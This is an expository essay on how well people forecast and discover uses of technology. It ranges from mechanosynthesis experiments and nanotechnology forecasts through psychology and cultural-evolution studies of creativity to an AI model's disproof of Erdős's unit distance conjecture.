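Nearly twenty years later, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, began to produce the evidence the committee had asked for. Its researchers tested mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting parts.

They used a scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary one moves a fine metal needle about a nanometre above a surface. A small current crosses the gap and changes so sharply with distance that a computer can use it to map individual atoms. Researchers have also pushed atoms around with such needles since about 1990. But they usually don't know exactly how the atoms at the needle's point are arranged, so the needle is an unreliable chemical tool.

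*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a microscope that reverses this arrangement. Its moving probe ends in the workpiece, a flat silicon terrace tens of nanometres wide. The terrace faces a second piece of silicon dotted with tall, rigid molecules, each of which acts as a needle. Because every molecule has the same known structure, each can serve as a standard tool as well as part of the microscope.

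Each molecule has three legs that fix it to the silicon, a cage-like body, and a head made of two carbon atoms with an iodine atom as a cap. To remove a hydrogen atom from the probe, the researchers:

1. raised the voltage until the iodine came off, which left a very reactive carbon atom at the top;
2. lined this atom up with the hydrogen atom they had chosen;
3. set the voltage to zero, so that no current could cause the reaction;
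4. moved the two surfaces together, a little further each time, and took a new image after each approach.

When the surfaces came within a certain distance, the hydrogen moved to the molecule, and it stayed there when they separated. According to the researchers' calculations, the hydrogen can't move at larger distances because there is an energy barrier, and close to absolute zero it has too little heat to get over it. The barrier shrinks as the surfaces approach and then disappears.

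Two papers from 2026 extended the method. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues added carbon in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They removed two hydrogen atoms to make a reactive site, then used a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms to leave the pair there. With a fresh tool, they could put a second pair beside the first or join it to the first to make a chain of four. Blue, Morin and colleagues worked on bare silicon and also removed silicon atoms in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*. The table gives the results, with temperatures in degrees above absolute zero.

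| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Remove a silicon atom, at 4 degrees | 63 of 63 | 100% |
| Remove a silicon atom, at 77 degrees | 100 of 100 | 100% |

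The perfect scores come from a redesigned tool. With the original tool, Blue and colleagues placed a carbon pair on bare silicon in 107 of 197 attempts (54%). In many of the other attempts, the tool pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then shortened the tool's legs and replaced the germanium atom that held its head to its body with a carbon atom, which bonds more strongly. The redesigned tool never left its carbon on the surface.

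These results answer Smalley's two objections if those are read as general claims. One molecule, with no extra fingers to control the neighbouring atoms, produced a chosen reaction at a chosen place more than nine times in ten, and a tool released what it was carrying. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a newsletter about preserving people at low temperatures, concludes that the fingers were "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions". Its writer would like the technology to succeed, but the conclusion follows from the experiments.

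One detail slightly favours Smalley. The carbon pair moves only if its bond to the tool breaks before its new bond to the surface. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the bond to the tool was very slightly stronger, so a simple comparison would have suggested that the carbon would stay on the tool. In practice it usually moved to the surface. Theory could not reliably predict the outcome when the bonds were so close in strength, which is why exploratory engineers are supposed to leave wide margins.

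The experiments leave most of Drexler's larger claim open. The longest carbon chain has four atoms, and the largest carbon pattern, an X made of nine separate pairs, has 18. To make ten kilograms of carbon products, a factory would have to place about 5 × 10^26 atoms. The researchers worked in a very good vacuum, at −269°C for most experiments and −196°C for some. Drexler designed his factories for room temperature, where atoms vibrate much more. The researchers also performed one operation at a time, and each molecule was used up once it reacted.

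Errors are another obstacle. If the four carbon steps in the table are independent, all four succeed in a row about 70% of the time. To have an even chance of completing a thousand steps without a mistake, a builder would need a failure rate of only about one in 1,400. Even 100 successes in 100 attempts would not show that a tool is this reliable, because a tool that failed 3% of the time would still have a one in twenty chance of such a run. A builder could instead correct mistakes along the way. Blue and colleagues did this on a small scale when they saw a stray silicon atom on the surface and removed it with another tool.

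All the researchers work or have worked for the company, which holds patents on the method and treats the data behind the silicon results as proprietary. Biostasis lists replication by others among the work still to be done.

### When would it arrive?

Forecasts of timing were less accurate. Feynman offered two prizes of $1,000 and did not expect to wait long for a winner of either. One was for an electric motor that would fit in a cube a sixty-fourth of an inch across. An engineer won it within a year, working patiently with ordinary small tools. The other was for shrinking a page of a book by a factor of 25,000, and nobody won it until 1985.

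Feynman also imagined telling the librarian at his university that in ten years all 120,000 of her books would fit on one library card. By his estimate of the information in a book, they would take up about 600 gigabytes. Memory cards that could hold that much went on sale 60 years later, in 2019.

Drexler was more careful about dates but still implied that the change would be quick. He wrote in 1986 that once biochemists had advanced molecular machines, progress would be "swift and dramatic". In 2006 he thought that the most impressive abilities might arrive sooner than most people expected. By 2013 he was saying that revolutionary results would not come quickly.

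The economist Robin Hanson criticised this side of Drexler's work in his Overcoming Bias post *My Critique Of Drexler*, a review of Drexler's 2013 book. Hanson admired *Nanosystems* and thought little in it was likely to be very wrong. He accepted that physical law allows factories hardly bigger than their products, with costs close to those of energy and raw materials. But he pointed out that people can infer almost nothing from this about how fast technology will reach those limits. The limits are compatible with growth continuing at today's rate for a few more centuries until it reaches them, or with much slower growth for thousands of years.

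Hanson guessed that people had come 10 to 30% of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*. He saw no sign of acceleration, so he guessed that the rest would take another one to three centuries. At a steady rate, his percentages imply about 60 to 240 more years, a little less than he guessed. Nobody knows how to measure the distance to full nanotechnology, so these are only guesses. One reader replied that Hanson was assuming human minds would do the work, and that machine intelligence might speed it up.

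Drexler worried that nanotechnology would give its first owners a sudden military advantage. Hanson thought he had confused the speed of a finished technology with the speed at which people will develop it. A jet can fly round the world in a couple of days, but this did not let the first industrial nation conquer everyone else. Drexler also expected that cheap abundance would make most people feel they had enough, which would give them less to fight over. Hanson replied that economists had mostly given up the idea that people stop wanting more when they get richer.

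This criticism does not undermine the method. The method does not support dates or social forecasts, so when an exploratory engineer adds them, readers should trust them no more than they would anyone else's. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay sympathetic to Drexler, similarly complains that the false optimism of enthusiasts who hoped to have his machines soon distracts from the real value of his work.

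### Uses that people expected

People often call Feynman's talk the origin of nanotechnology, but Toumey (2008), in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, asks how much influence it had. If later researchers were not following the talk, its correct predictions are better evidence of foresight, because people did not make them come true by carrying out his plan.

Feynman proposed many uses in the talk, and several of the important ones came about. He wanted computers with wires 10 to 100 atoms thick, and expected that with millions of times more parts they could do new kinds of things, such as recognise a face. People now unlock their phones by face recognition. He also asked for a much better electron microscope, and suggested that designers might get round a known limit by giving up symmetrical lenses. Physicists did this in the 1990s, and their microscopes can show individual atoms.

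Feynman was less sure what small machines would be used for, and said "Who knows?" He then passed on a suggestion from his friend Albert Hibbs that a patient might swallow a tiny mechanical surgeon, which would travel to the heart and cut out a faulty valve.

*Engines of Creation* has a more ambitious list. In the foreword, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky picked out very strong and light materials, better spacecraft, devices that would enter cells and repair them, a cure for ageing, and intelligent machines. Drexler did not think his list was complete, because he expected the technology to change the world in more ways than people could imagine.

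The US government gave a third list when it announced its National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. The list included materials ten times stronger than steel, a device the size of a sugar cube that could hold the contents of the Library of Congress, better solar cells, cleaner water, the detection of tumours only a few cells across, and new ways to deliver drugs and genes in the body. The table compares some uses from the three lists with what had happened by 2026.

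| Expected use | Who named it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Very dense storage of information | Feynman, US government | In everyday use |
| Much smaller and more powerful computers | Feynman, Drexler, US government | In everyday use |
| Microscopes that show single atoms | Feynman | In laboratory use |
| Delivery of drugs and genes | US government | In medical use |
| Materials many times stronger than steel | Drexler, US government | Single nanotubes are this strong, but large pieces made from them are not |
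| Surgical machines that travel through the blood | Feynman, Drexler | Not in routine use; patients can swallow a camera, but it cannot operate |
| Making any stable substance by placing its atoms | Feynman, Drexler | A few atoms at a time |

The uses that came about mostly serve purposes people already had, such as storing text, calculating, seeing small things and treating disease. Forecasters were less successful at predicting the methods than the purposes. Chip makers print patterns on silicon with light instead of using Feynman's shrinking lathes. Their method is closer to his idea of building circuits up in thin layers. Feynman also thought biologists would read the order of the units in DNA with a better microscope, but they found chemical methods in the 1970s, long before microscopes were good enough.

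Spaceflight is a similar case. In *Space and Advanced Technology*, published in L5 News in 1984, Drexler predicted that AI, robots and molecular technology would make spaceflight affordable. Launches have since become much cheaper, mainly because companies learned to land and reuse rockets.

Drexler did foresee one important route, protein design. In 1986 biochemists could not predict how natural proteins fold, and some had given up hope of designing new ones soon. Drexler argued that design was the easier problem, because an engineer can choose a protein that folds predictably, while natural proteins only have to fold correctly. Researchers made a protein with an entirely new shape in 2003, well over a decade before anyone could reliably predict the folding of natural ones.

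People can be wrong even about what they themselves foresaw. In 2006 Drexler described removing carbon dioxide from the air to limit global warming, a use he said *Engines of Creation* had left out. But the book describes solar-powered machines that would take carbon dioxide from the air and put the carbon back underground. In 2006 he added an estimate that removing 100 parts per million, and compressing the gas for storage, would need several terawatts of power for ten years. Textbook thermodynamics gives a minimum of a little under two terawatts, so the estimate allows for some inefficiency, but not for the carbon dioxide that the oceans would release as the concentration in the air fell.

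### The trillion-dollar market

In 2001, officials at the US National Science Foundation published a forecast that the world market for nanotechnology would reach $1 trillion a year within 10 to 15 years. They expected about $340 billion of this to come from materials, $300 billion from electronics and $180 billion from medicines.

Whether they were right depends on what counts as nanotechnology. The consultancy Lux Research added up the full price of every product that contained some nanotechnology and arrived at well over $1 trillion for 2014. BCC Research, which tried to count only the nanotechnology itself, estimated about $26 billion for the same year. A phone that sells for $600 may add its full price to the larger total and a few dollars to the smaller one. Much of the electronics would also have existed without any government initiative, since chip makers had been shrinking their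 transistors for decades and got below 100 nanometres in the early 2000s. Drexler pointed out that, in research too, many scientists who already worked on small particles and thin coatings found that interest grew when they called their work nanotechnology.

### Uses that the lists left out

Some common uses of nanotechnology appear in neither Feynman's talk nor *Engines of Creation*. The coloured line on many home pregnancy and Covid tests consists of gold particles a few tens of nanometres across, which look red at that size. Some televisions use quantum dots, crystals so small that their size determines the colour of the light they give off. Feynman came fairly close to quantum dots when he said that very small devices would obey the laws of quantum mechanics and that designers could use their energy levels, but he did not say for what purpose.

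The most valuable medical example so far is probably the lipid nanoparticle, a fatty droplet about 100 nanometres across that carries the mRNA in the main mRNA vaccines against Covid. Messenger RNA, or mRNA, is a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. In these vaccines the protein is one from the virus, which the immune system can then learn to recognise. On its own, mRNA breaks down quickly in the body and has trouble entering cells. The droplet protects the mRNA, and cells take the droplet in. It then reaches an acidic compartment in the cell, where some of its fats become positively charged, which helps to break the compartment open and release the mRNA.

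Neither Feynman nor Drexler named this use. The closest idea in *Engines of Creation* is its much more elaborate machines for repairing cells. The American list of 2000 included gene delivery, which is the right category, but a reader could not have worked out from it that the result would be a vaccine or that the vaccine would contain RNA.

Specialists had already got much further. In 1978 researchers used fatty droplets to put mRNA into cells, and in 1993 a French team injected mice with droplets containing mRNA from an influenza virus and found that the mice's immune systems responded. Specialists had therefore proposed this use and tested it in animals 27 years before the first Covid vaccines, and seven years before the US government published its list. They lacked two complementary technologies: fats that could deliver the mRNA efficiently without being too toxic, and a chemical change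 to the mRNA that kept it from setting off inflammation. Researchers found the chemical change in 2005, and work on other RNA drugs produced suitable fats over the following decade.

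## Do intelligence and knowledge change how many uses are found?

The researchers who injected mice with droplets of mRNA in 1993 thought of a use that Feynman had missed in 1959. They did not need to be cleverer than him, because they knew things about cells and viruses that nobody knew in 1959. Intelligence and knowledge are hard to separate, because able people tend to learn more, and people who have learned more do better on tests of ability. Studies of people and other animals separate them only partly.

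### Uses for a brick

Psychologists usually measure how many uses a person can think of with the alternative uses test. In the version described in *Characterizing Creative Thinking and Creative Achievements*, people had three minutes each to name new uses for a brick, a newspaper and a shoe. A brick could be a paperweight, for example, or a stand for a book. Two trained coders counted each person's ideas and the number of categories they fell into, and rated how original each idea was from 1 to 5. (AI models have taken similar tests and done well.)

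*The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) combined 849 correlations between intelligence and tests of this kind, from 112 studies with 34,610 participants. The overall correlation was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and it was the same for the alternative uses test alone. If both scores follow the usual bell curve, then of two people, the one with the higher intelligence score will also do better on the uses test about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

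Intelligence correlated more strongly with how original people's ideas were (0.31) than with how many they had (0.20). When researchers presented the test as a game, the correlation fell to 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge predicted the scores about equally well, so these studies do not show which of the two matters more.

Memory seems to matter more than either. Miroshnik, Forthmann and colleagues (2023) combined 47 studies and found a correlation of 0.47 between such scores and the ability to retrieve things from memory. Psychologists test this ability by, for example, asking people to name as many animals as they can in a minute. Someone who lists many uses for a brick may mostly be remembering what they have seen people do with bricks. In *Serial Order Effect in Divergent Thinking in Five- to Six-Year-Olds*, researchers recorded whether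 children recalled each use from experience or worked it out. Among the first few uses a child named, originality was more strongly linked to working a use out than to recalling it.

The alternative uses test has two limits as evidence about technology. Nobody checks whether the uses would work, so a person can get credit for an original idea that would fail. The test also asks about familiar objects, such as bricks, so it covers only uses that people overlook, not uses they wouldn't believe possible until they were taught more.

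### Patents and test scores

Real achievements are a better guide than lists of ideas, but they correlate less strongly with intelligence. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, found a correlation of 0.16 across 30 studies, and it was higher for science than for the arts. Much of this research relies on a questionnaire in which people report their own achievements, and the analysis left out studies of exceptionally able people, as Wai and Brown (2021) note in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*.

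The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth fills part of this gap. Since 1971 it has followed more than 5,000 Americans, most of whom took the SAT, a college entrance exam, at about 12 or 13. The exam is meant for students about five years older, so it can distinguish children who would all get nearly full marks on a test for their own age. The table gives the share of each of two groups that held at least one patent by their thirties, as reported in Newswise's *SAT accurate predictor of future creativity and success for bright kids*.

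| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Scored in the top one in 10,000 before age 13 | 17.8% | 4.3% |
| Graduate students at leading US science and engineering programmes | 32.1% | 20.9% |

About 1% of American adults hold a patent, so both groups did far better than average. Differences in ability within the top 1% also matter. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* followed 1,586 people who had scored in the top 1% in mathematics by age 13, and grouped them by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. In each group, those with higher scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication more than 25 years later.

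This result counts against the popular idea that intelligence stops mattering for creativity above some threshold, often put at an IQ of 120. Wai and Brown reviewed the research and found little consistent support for that idea. The result also shows that staying at university longer does not fully explain why high scorers got more patents. But two people with doctorates may have studied different subjects at very different universities, and some subjects, such as philosophy, offer few chances to patent anything.

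Education and opportunity explain some of the difference in patents. The graduate students, chosen for their scientific training, had more patents than the people chosen as children for a test score that only one child in 10,000 could reach. In the group chosen as children, men were four times as likely as women to hold a patent, and it is hard to see how ability could explain a gap that large among people selected by the same test. The gap was much smaller among the graduate students, who had all chosen technical subjects.

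Equally able groups can also patent at different rates. About 15% of the ablest people in the study held patents, but *When lightning strikes twice* (Makel and colleagues, 2016) found that only 9% of 259 people whom Duke University had identified as equally gifted held patents by age 40. Wai and Brown also describe research in which talented children with more opportunities to study science and mathematics before college later earned more patents, even after some adjustment for their mathematical ability.

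Family income also has a large effect. In a 2019 study, the economist Alex Bell and colleagues linked American patents to tax records. Children whose parents were in the top 1% of earners were about ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Differences in mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children.

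Ability probably helps people invent things, but these figures don't establish how much. A patent is also only a rough sign of a new use, because many patents cover better ways of doing things people already do.

### What stops people from seeing a use

People often miss a use even when they know every fact they need. The German psychologist Karl Duncker showed this in the 1930s with an experiment now called the candle problem. He gave people candles, matches, tacks and small cardboard boxes, and asked them to fix the candles to a door at eye level. The solution is to tack a box to the door and stand a candle on it. All seven people who were given empty boxes solved the problem, but only three of another seven did when the boxes held the candles, matches and tacks.

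Duncker called the obstacle functional fixedness, which means seeing an object serve one purpose makes it harder to think of another. His groups were tiny, but in 1952 the psychologist Robert Adamson repeated the experiment with 57 people and got a similar result. About 86% succeeded with empty boxes and 41% with full ones.

Young children are less affected. Tim German and Margaret Anne Defeyter (2000) asked children aged five to seven to help a toy bear reach a high shelf, using building blocks and a box. The blocks alone didn't make a tall enough tower, so the children had to turn the box over and build on top of it. Six- and seven-year-olds took longer to think of this if the box had first held the other objects. Five-year-olds didn't, and when the box had held the objects, they found the solution faster than the older children.

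German and Defeyter's explanation is that by about six, children have learned to think of an object as being *for* something, usually whatever its maker intended. Five-year-olds are more willing to accept any goal the object could serve. So in this experiment, knowing more made a use harder to find. German and the anthropologist Clark Barrett later found the same effect among the Shuar, a people of the Ecuadorian Amazon who had relatively few manufactured objects, so it does not depend on growing up among factory-made goods.

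The American psychologist Tony McCaffrey developed a way round the obstacle. *Innovation relies on the obscure* (Bownds, 2012) describes one of McCaffrey's puzzles, in which a person must fasten two heavy steel rings together using only a long candle, a match and a two-inch steel cube. Melted wax is too weak to hold the rings. The solution is to scrape the wax off the candle with the edge of the cube and tie the rings together with the wick.

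Most people don't think of the wick as string because the word "wick" suggests burning. In McCaffrey's generic-parts technique, a person asks two questions about each object:

- Can it be broken down into smaller parts?
- Does its description imply a use?

If the description does imply a use, the person replaces it with one that doesn't. A candle is described as wax and a wick, the wick as a string, and the string as long fibres twisted together. The last description makes it fairly obvious that the fibres could tie something.

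McCaffrey tested the technique on eight puzzles. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Stumped by a Problem?*, people who had learned it solved more than 80% of them, 67% more than people who had not, so the untrained group must have solved about half.

This is a large effect for a short piece of advice. The training did not make people more intelligent or teach them anything new about candles, so the untrained group failed mostly because of how they searched. However, each puzzle had a known solution that depended on an overlooked feature, which is what the technique helps people find. A chemist in 1890 who broke uranium down into more and more generic parts would have got as far as "heavy metal atoms" and still known nothing about fission.

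### Apes, crows and children

Animals can find uses that young children miss. In 2002, researchers at Oxford put a small bucket of food at the bottom of a vertical tube and gave a New Caledonian crow named Betty a straight piece of wire. In nine of ten trials, she bent the wire into a hook and lifted the bucket out. She may have been applying an old habit to a new material rather than inventing the technique, because other researchers reported in 2016 that wild crows of the same species often bend twigs when they make tools.

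Sarah Beck and colleagues gave children the same problem in 2011. Children aged three to five almost never made a hook, and children did not reach adult levels until about age eight. But from the age of four, most could pick out a ready-made hook as the right tool, and even the youngest could easily make one after watching an adult.

Testing one group of apes can give a misleading picture of the species. In 2007, researchers in Leipzig put a peanut out of reach in a narrow tube, with a little water under it. All five orangutans they tested took water from a drinker and spat it into the tube until the peanut floated up. None of the chimpanzees or gorillas they tested succeeded, which suggested that orangutans could find a use for water that other apes could not. But when the researchers tested apes from other places, a fifth of the chimpanzees solved the problem and none of the orangutans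 did.

The researchers found some evidence that functional fixedness had held back the first chimpanzees, who were used to drinking from the water supply. This suggests that an animal's history can matter as much as its species. When children were given a similar task, 8% of four-year-olds and 58% of eight-year-olds solved it.

Wild chimpanzees provide further evidence of this. Some communities in West Africa crack nuts by putting them on one stone and hitting them with another, while others never do, although they have both nuts and stones. In a study published in 2022, Kathelijne Koops and colleagues left nuts and stones for a community in Guinea that doesn't crack nuts, though chimpanzees a few kilometres away do so every day. None of the chimpanzees in the study cracked any. The two communities have much the same brains, so they probably differ in the knowledge passed down to them.

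However, knowledge alone does not close the gap between apes and people. In the 1990s, archaeologists showed a captive bonobo named Kanzi how to strike sharp flakes from a stone and use them to cut the cord around a box of food. He learned to do this, and he discovered on his own that he could also break a stone by throwing it at a hard floor. But after years of practice, his flakes were still cruder than those human ancestors made 2.6 million years ago.

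Young children are not much better than apes at solving physical problems alone. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a large set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. On questions about space, quantity, cause and tools, the children and the chimpanzees were both right about 68% of the time. On social tasks, which included learning a solution by watching someone, the children scored about 74% and the apes about half that. Adults would do much better than chimpanzees on both kinds of test, but they have had decades to learn from other people.

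### The explorers who starved

The anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argue that accumulated culture explains most of what people can do with the world around them. One of their main examples, in the 2011 paper *The Cultural Niche*, is Sir John Franklin's expedition to find a sea route north of Canada. Ice trapped his two ships near King William Island in 1846. All 129 men died, many from hunger and disease, in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries.

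The Inuit knew how to turn the animals around them into food, clothing, heat and shelter. In winter they waited at the small holes in the ice where seals breathe, and caught the seals with a harpoon whose head came off in the animal but stayed attached to a line. They burned the fat in stone lamps to melt ice for drinking water, and sewed caribou skins into very warm clothing. Franklin's men were surrounded by the same seals, snow and caribou for about two years but did not work out these uses, even though Boyd and colleagues assume they were as intelligent as the Inuit.

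Roald Amundsen and six companions spent two winters on the same island from 1903 and returned safely. They learned from the local Inuit how to dress in furs, build snow houses and drive dogs. There is no reason to think that Amundsen's men were much cleverer than Franklin's.

Comparing the two expeditions is not a controlled experiment, though. Franklin had far more men to feed, in a place that supported only small groups of people and where even the Inuit sometimes starved. Many of his men were probably too ill to hunt well. They were also trying to leave, while Amundsen had chosen his harbour and had plenty of supplies.

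Boyd and colleagues give a better example, the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people, who knew how to make kayaks, bows and certain fishing spears. The survivors went without these tools for about forty years, although they must have known the tools had once existed and what they were for. They began to make them again only after a group of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island and showed them how. Neither their brains nor their environment had changed, so this comes close to an experiment in which only knowledge was removed and then restored.

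Culture can even preserve a practice that a clever individual would abandon. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. People who depend on it spend a long time soaking and toasting it. Someone who skipped a few steps might notice nothing wrong, because small amounts of cyanide have no taste and take years to cause serious harm. The paper also argues that fairly weak intelligence, applied by many people over many generations, can produce better solutions than any single genius.

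### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested part of this argument in an experiment published in 2019. People tried to make a wheel with four spokes roll as fast as possible down a sloping track one metre long. Each spoke had a weight that they could slide to any of 12 positions, which gives 12^4, or 20,736, possible arrangements.

Two things affect the wheel's speed. It accelerates more easily if the weights are close to the hub, and it gets a better start if the weights are placed so that gravity helps to turn it. Participants worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts and could see the last two arrangements the person before them had tried, with their speeds. Afterwards, each person predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. In some chains, people could also leave a short written theory for the next person.

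The wheels got faster along the chains, and those of later participants came close to the maximum possible speed of 154 metres an hour. But people at the end of a chain did no better on the test of understanding than people at the start. Written theories did not help much. They often covered only one of the two factors, and people who received such a theory tended to neglect the other. Derex and colleagues concluded that a technology can improve over generations even if nobody understands why.

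Later experiments have weakened this conclusion. François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon used a similar wheel and found that people's technical reasoning was important. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues then repeated the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). Their wheels also got faster. Scores on the test of understanding had no clear relationship to speed, but people who wrote better theories tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues graded the theories from 0 to 4, and the grade rose by about 0.4 points with each participant from the first to the fourth.

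Högberg and colleagues argue that the original test measured the wrong thing, because participants practised building wheels but then had to compare pictures of them. All the participants had also studied some physics at school, so they began with some relevant knowledge.

A more basic problem is that the researchers told everyone what the wheel was for. Participants only had to improve its performance, and after each attempt they immediately learned how well they had done. The experiment therefore does not show that a chain of people could discover a new purpose for a wheel without understanding anything about it.

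Other experiments suggest that reasoning and culture both contribute. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) compared people with simple computer programs in a game about making virtual objects. Reasoning gave the people an important advantage in finding innovations, but groups made more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time. Large populations divided into partly connected groups did best. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, people who had never made a basket planned and built one, and those who worked alone improved their designs over several attempts.

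Understanding is most useful when circumstances change. Someone who copies a recipe can keep using it as long as the ingredients stay the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people will often need to know why a technique worked if the usual material runs out or an old tool has to do a new job. Finding a new use for something often requires the same understanding.

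### More ability or more knowledge?

The table shows what the two accounts would predict for an agent that gains ability but no new knowledge, and for one that gains knowledge but no ability.

| Change | If individual ability does most of the work | If accumulated culture does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| More ability, same knowledge | Many more uses, including some that nobody has thought of | A few more uses, mostly of familiar things |
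| Same ability, more knowledge | More uses, but only those the agent can work out | Many more uses, including some the agent cannot explain |

The evidence suggests that knowledge passed on through culture helps people find more uses, even when their inborn ability stays the same. People in the twentieth century invented the air conditioner with much the same brains as people in the tenth. The comparison is not perfect, because better food and schooling raised scores on intelligence tests by roughly three IQ points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. But schooling itself passes on knowledge, so part of that rise is also due to culture. The Polar Inuit lost and regained their kayaks within a lifetime, too quickly for a change in inborn ability to be the cause.

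The effect of greater ability is harder to judge. People overlook many uses that their knowledge makes possible. In McCaffrey's puzzles, untrained people missed about half the solutions even though they knew all the relevant facts. A more able agent with the same knowledge should find many more of these uses. But Franklin's men had strong reasons to find new uses for seals and snow, and two years of effort did not save them. They lacked facts that they could have learned only from the Inuit or from much trial and error.

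A calculation shows how intelligence and knowledge interact. Suppose someone knows of 100 things, and about 50 of the 4,950 possible pairs are useful, as with the inventor's 100 components. A person with time to check 990 pairs, chosen at random, will find about ten useful ones. Someone five times as fast can check every pair in that time and find all 50. After that, no useful pairs are left among those 100 things.

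Suppose the slower person instead knows 1,000 things. These form 499,500 pairs, of which about 5,000 are useful if the rate is still one in a hundred. But if the person still checks only 990 pairs at random, they will find about ten useful ones. The extra knowledge makes far more uses possible without helping the person find them. It helps if it also shows which pairs are worth checking, or if it includes uses that other people have already found.

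Most of what people inherit is of this last kind. A child who learns to make a harpoon does not have to search for a use that earlier people already found and tested. This is probably why culture has added so much to what people of ordinary ability can do. It also makes history a poor guide to what a much more able agent could do with the same facts. People have rarely been able to check more than a tiny fraction of the combinations their knowledge allowed, so many useful ones may remain undiscovered.

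Human evidence cannot settle how many uses a far more capable agent would find. The tests and patent records cover only the range of human ability, which is narrow compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees. A correlation of 0.25 within that range is almost useless for predicting what an agent far outside it would find, just as differences among chimpanzees would not have helped predict what humans could do.

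A mathematical model gives one reason to expect that culture would matter less to such an agent. In *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, learning from others became established only among agents of intermediate capacity. Less capable agents did not give one another reliable enough information, and highly capable ones hardly needed it. Humans seem to be a counterexample, since they are very capable and still learn most of what they know from others. The researchers reply that people keep changing their own environment, which may keep them in the intermediate range. A more capable agent that kept inventing things would also change its environment, so it might still need to learn from others.

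## Have AI systems found uses that people missed?

AI systems test more directly what a capable agent can do with existing knowledge. A system that has learned from the published literature starts from much the same facts as the people who wrote it. If it finds something they missed, the difference comes from how widely, how long or how well it searched.

Mathematics and software are good places to look for uses that people missed. A theorem from 1964 has not changed since then, anyone can read the code of an open-source program, and specialists have studied both for decades. If someone finds a new use for an old theorem, people could almost certainly have found it earlier. Such uses usually answer a question in another branch of mathematics, so they are only a partial guide to finding uses for a drug or a machine.

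### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking a grid until a longer distance became the unit. Because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², most points in a large grid have 16 others at a distance of √65, which gives about 8n pairs. Better choices of distance give more, but the total grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs would be less than n raised to that exponent once n was large enough.

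An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May. It found larger and larger sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs one unit apart, where ε is a fixed number above zero. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, simplified the proof and commented on it in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. In their version ε is only about 6 × 10^−38, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed ε above zero.

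The points on Erdős's grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems, in which each number has f coordinates and each coordinate is itself a point on a flat surface. The construction has three steps:

1. Find many numbers whose size is exactly 1 in every coordinate.
2. Take all the numbers in a limited region. Adding a number from step 1 to one that is well inside the region gives another number in the region.
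3. Keep only one coordinate of each number. The two members of each pair are still exactly one unit apart.

Suppose this produces n = A^f points with an average of B^f partners each, where B is greater than 1. There are then roughly (A × B)^f pairs, or n^(1 + log B / log A). If A were 1,000 and B were 2, the exponent would be about 1.1. Erdős had in effect kept one number system and used more and more primes, while the model kept the primes fixed and let f grow.

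Mathematicians already had the tools for this. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich published in 1964 gives an infinite series of suitable number systems, and the first step resembles a method from 2007. Since the 1980s people had used such series to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres, which are naturally problems in many dimensions, while Erdős's problem is about a flat surface.

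Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, said that to find the construction, a mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think other number systems worth exploring, and know the relevant number theory. If one mathematician in ten met each condition, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet all four.

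The mathematics was also misleading. Will Sawin showed that anyone who tried a single richer number system would have got Erdős's old result again, with no hint that the choice of system mattered. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the number of coordinates grow, but he found that approach frightening because it often fails and takes a long time to work through.

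Specialists understood the result quickly. Daniel Litt, who checked it for OpenAI, soon convinced himself that it was right. The simplified proof takes a few pages and assumes about a year of graduate number theory. Nobody had a reason to ask these experts for a counterexample earlier, but Melanie Matchett Wood thought that if someone had asked them a month before, they would have found one with about as much work as they put into reading the model's proof.

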